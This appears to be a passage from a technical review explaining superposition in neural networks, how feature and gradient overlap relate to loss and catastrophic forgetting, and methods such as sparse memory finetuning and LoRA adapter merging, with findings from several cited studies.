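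The result shows why a useful memory cannot replace similar embeddings with orthogonal ones: it would have no way to match a new question to the right key. The result does not rule out memories that keep the original embeddings for search and correct for their overlaps in the readout, as the pseudo-inverse does. Keyword search avoided both forgetting and false recall in the tests, but its results agreed with those of semantic search for only 15.5% of queries.

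### More features than dimensions

A *feature* is a property of the input that a neural network represents, such as whether a text is in French. *Superposition* means representing more features than there are dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) made the idea prominent. It trained small networks to compress many features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct them. Each feature has a direction, and the hidden vector is the sum of the directions of the active features, each multiplied by that feature's value.

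The smallest example has two features in one dimension, with directions +1 and −1. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the hidden value is 1. Multiplying it by each direction gives 1 for the first feature and −1 for the second. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0, then changes the −1 to the correct value, 0. Reconstruction fails only when both features are active. If each is active 1% of the time, independently, that happens on average once in 10,000 inputs.

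Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that the best linear readout would leave at least half the variance of each feature unexplained in this example. With a ReLU, the unexplained share approaches 0 as the features become rarer. Interference is low because the features are rarely active together and the readout has a threshold. Near-orthogonality does not contribute, since the two directions have an overlap of −1.

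Small overlaps still matter in higher dimensions, and so does the number of features active at once. If k features are active and each leaks into another feature by at most μ, the total leak into that feature can reach kμ. Shi and colleagues review proofs that a single linear readout needs a width that grows nearly as k², but only logarithmically with the number of possible features. A method that searches for the smallest set of features consistent with the hidden vector can work with a width roughly proportional to k. A space can therefore hold exponentially many features only if few of them are active at a time.

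### Overlap and loss in language models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used superposition to explain why larger language models make better predictions. When their small networks represented all the features, loss (the error that training reduces) fell in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, over a wide range of feature frequencies. This is because an active feature adds an error to every other feature's output in proportion to their overlap, the loss counts squared errors, and squared overlaps average about 1/d. If a few features were much more common than the rest, the loss followed a different power of d.

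They then examined four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The last layer of each model has one vector for each of the tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) it can produce, in at most a few thousand dimensions. The mean squared overlap of these vectors fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. This is some of the best evidence that extra dimensions reduce overlap in trained models.

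The 1/d scaling implies that the effective dimension of the output vectors, calculated without subtracting their mean, grows roughly in proportion to width. It doesn't show that the vectors are as spread out as random ones. If a model's vectors varied in only a tenth of the available dimensions, their squared overlaps would be ten times as large but would still fall as 1/d.

The link from overlap to loss is less direct. Liu and colleagues found that the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as d to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1. But wider models in these families are also deeper. They acknowledge that depth also contributes to the loss, and that its contribution would have to shrink at a similar rate for their explanation to fit. An experiment that changed the overlaps at a fixed width would be more convincing.

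Among small networks of the same width, those with stronger superposition had lower loss, even though their features overlapped more. Representing a feature with some interference led to lower loss than leaving it out.

### When overlap helps

The features in those small networks were independent. When features occur together, training may give them overlapping directions because the interference is useful. Suppose two words always appear together, and a network represents both with the same vector, of length 1/√2. When they appear, each word's readout receives 1/2 from its own vector and 1/2 from the other word's, so half of the correct total of 1 comes from interference.

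In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found this effect in networks trained on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage, and the network had to reconstruct the list from a much shorter vector. The network placed related words close together, so "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas". The months formed a circle. Clusters of related words were clearest when the vector had 200 dimensions and weaker when it had 800, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training.

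Elhage and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in their simpler networks, which represented correlated features in orthogonal directions when there were enough dimensions and in nearby directions when there were not.

This kind of overlap causes errors when words that usually appear together are separated. If only one of the two words appears, both readouts give 1/2. Prieto and colleagues found that their networks use a threshold to suppress such false signals. Overlap therefore helps to reconstruct typical passages but can make exceptions harder to represent, which matters for a memory of single events.

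### Do wider networks forget less?

The experiments so far concern vectors that a network has finished learning. When a network learns one task after another, later training can also erase what it learned before, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. The relevant vectors here are gradients. A gradient has one coordinate for each weight in the network and gives the effect of a small change in that weight on the loss. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for an old and a new task, a small training step of size η on the new task changes the old task's loss by about

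−η (g₁ · g₂).

A small training step on a new task barely changes the loss on an old task if the two tasks' gradients are orthogonal, but increases it if the gradients point in opposing directions. For one layer and one example, the gradient is the outer product of the error at the layer's output and the layer's input. The dot product of two such gradients is therefore the dot product of the inputs times the dot product of the errors, so it can be small because either the inputs or the errors are nearly orthogonal.

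In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021), Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers to recognize handwritten digits at five successive rotations. Accuracy on earlier rotations fell from its peak by an average of 36.9 percentage points with 32 units per layer, and by 26.7 points with 2,048. Gradients for different tasks were also closer to perpendicular in wider networks.

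The number of dimensions is unlikely to explain the change in angle. Even the narrowest network has about 26,000 weights, so the angle between two random gradients would already be within about half a degree of 90. A clear departure from 90 degrees must come from something the tasks have in common. More layers also add dimensions to the gradient, but they did not reduce forgetting. Of two networks with about 670,000 weights each, the one with eight layers showed more forgetting (32.1 points) than the wider one with two layers (29.6 points).

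Wider networks also had sparser gradients, and their weights moved less during training. Mirzadeh and colleagues offer all three differences as possible explanations without separating their effects.

Later work suggests that forgetting depends on how much the weights move during training. In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger and colleagues (2023) found that extra width no longer reduced forgetting when they trained the network fully on each task. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) explain why in *The Importance of Being Lazy*. When networks are scaled in the usual way, the internal features of wider networks change less during training, which is known as lazy training. Longer training changes the features more and removes the benefit of extra width.

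Graldi and colleagues tested this by training image classifiers on successive groups of classes, using both the usual scaling and a second one that keeps the amount of feature change the same at every width. Forgetting fell with width only under the usual scaling. When they varied the amount of feature change directly, forgetting rose sharply beyond a certain level. This is the most direct test of the dimension explanation for forgetting, and the result goes against it, because extra width helped only when it also reduced feature change. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) also finds that, with early stopping, width helps in the lazy regime, where features change little.

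Results from language models are mixed. *CapTrack* (2026) compared small, medium and large models after further training and found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting, although smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that mixing in the original training data, or text generated by the model itself, greatly reduced forgetting, but only if the model had enough capacity for both old and new material. Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters.

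### Measured overlap and measured forgetting

Few studies of language models measure overlap and forgetting for the same items. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) does so using gradients. Among questions whose gradients opposed those of the new training, it compared the third with the strongest opposition to the third with the weakest. On a broad knowledge test, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot 137 questions in the strongest third and 4 in the weakest. On a medical test, the numbers were 113 and 37.

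This is good evidence that the direction of a gradient predicts which knowledge a model will lose, but not evidence for random near-orthogonality. Random gradients in 1.5 billion dimensions would overlap by about 0.00003, so chance overlaps are negligible and forgetting depends on real relationships between questions.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) cites several studies in which tasks of intermediate similarity interfered most. The product of inputs and errors may explain this. The inputs of unrelated tasks overlap little. Nearly identical tasks need the same changes, so training on one helps the other. Tasks in between can share inputs while requiring different outputs.

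### Updating only a few memory slots

Another approach is to limit which weights can change. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) uses language models with memory layers. These layers are large tables of slots, and each input activates only a few slots. When the model learns a new fact, training updates only the slots that the fact activates strongly and that the original training data seldom used.

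"Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning" compares three ways of training a language model on new facts. Sparse memory finetuning, which updates only the memory slots most specific to the new facts, lowered the model's score on an existing set of questions by 11%. The score fell by 71% with LoRA, which trains a small added set of weights, and by 89% when training could change all the weights. All three methods learned the new facts equally well.

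The comparison shows that the choice of weights matters a great deal. Changing few slots and choosing slots that other knowledge does not depend on could both contribute to the benefit, and changing an equally small random set of slots would separate the two effects. As in sparse coding in the brain, each memory changes few connections, but in this method training data and a deliberate selection rule determine which ones.

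*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to models built without them, again with little forgetting. It also tested a second rule for choosing slots, which preserved old knowledge better when the new material gave only a weak training signal. The balance between learning and forgetting therefore depended on the task.

### Merging separately trained updates

With LoRA, developers can train a separate update, or adapter, for each task and later add several to the same model. Each adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two much smaller matrices. *LoRI* (2025) argues from high-dimensional geometry that its adapters are nearly orthogonal with high probability, so they should merge with little interference. Two random updates to a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights would have an overlap of about 0.001. The paper acknowledges that some interference remains,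 especially when the adapters are simply added together.

Orthogonal updates can still interfere badly. Suppose one adapter connects input 1 to output 1, and another connects input 1 to output 2. Their weight vectors are orthogonal because no weight is nonzero in both. Yet when input 1 is active, the merged model outputs (1, 1), while the first task needs (1, 0). In terms of the linear memory, the two updates have orthogonal values but the same key.

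Experiments give mixed evidence on whether making adapters more orthogonal reduces interference when they are merged. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) found that the average accuracy of merged models rose as their adapters were made more orthogonal. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) enforced exact orthogonality during merging and found that this did not by itself keep the adapters' meanings separate or let them combine properly. The studies measured different things, and an adapter can stay accurate on its own task without combining well with another.

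*Unraveling LoRA Interference* (2025) more directly measures the relevant overlap, which is between a second adapter added to a model and the first task's hidden vectors. The second adapter disturbs the first task only through its response to these vectors, so ideally it would not respond to any of them. But in the language model RoBERTa-large, the vectors varied in as many directions as there were samples, so in general no adapter could avoid them all. The method therefore restricts the second adapter before training to minimize its response. If most of the variance lies in a few directions, avoiding those would remove most of the interference, but the second task may need the same directions.
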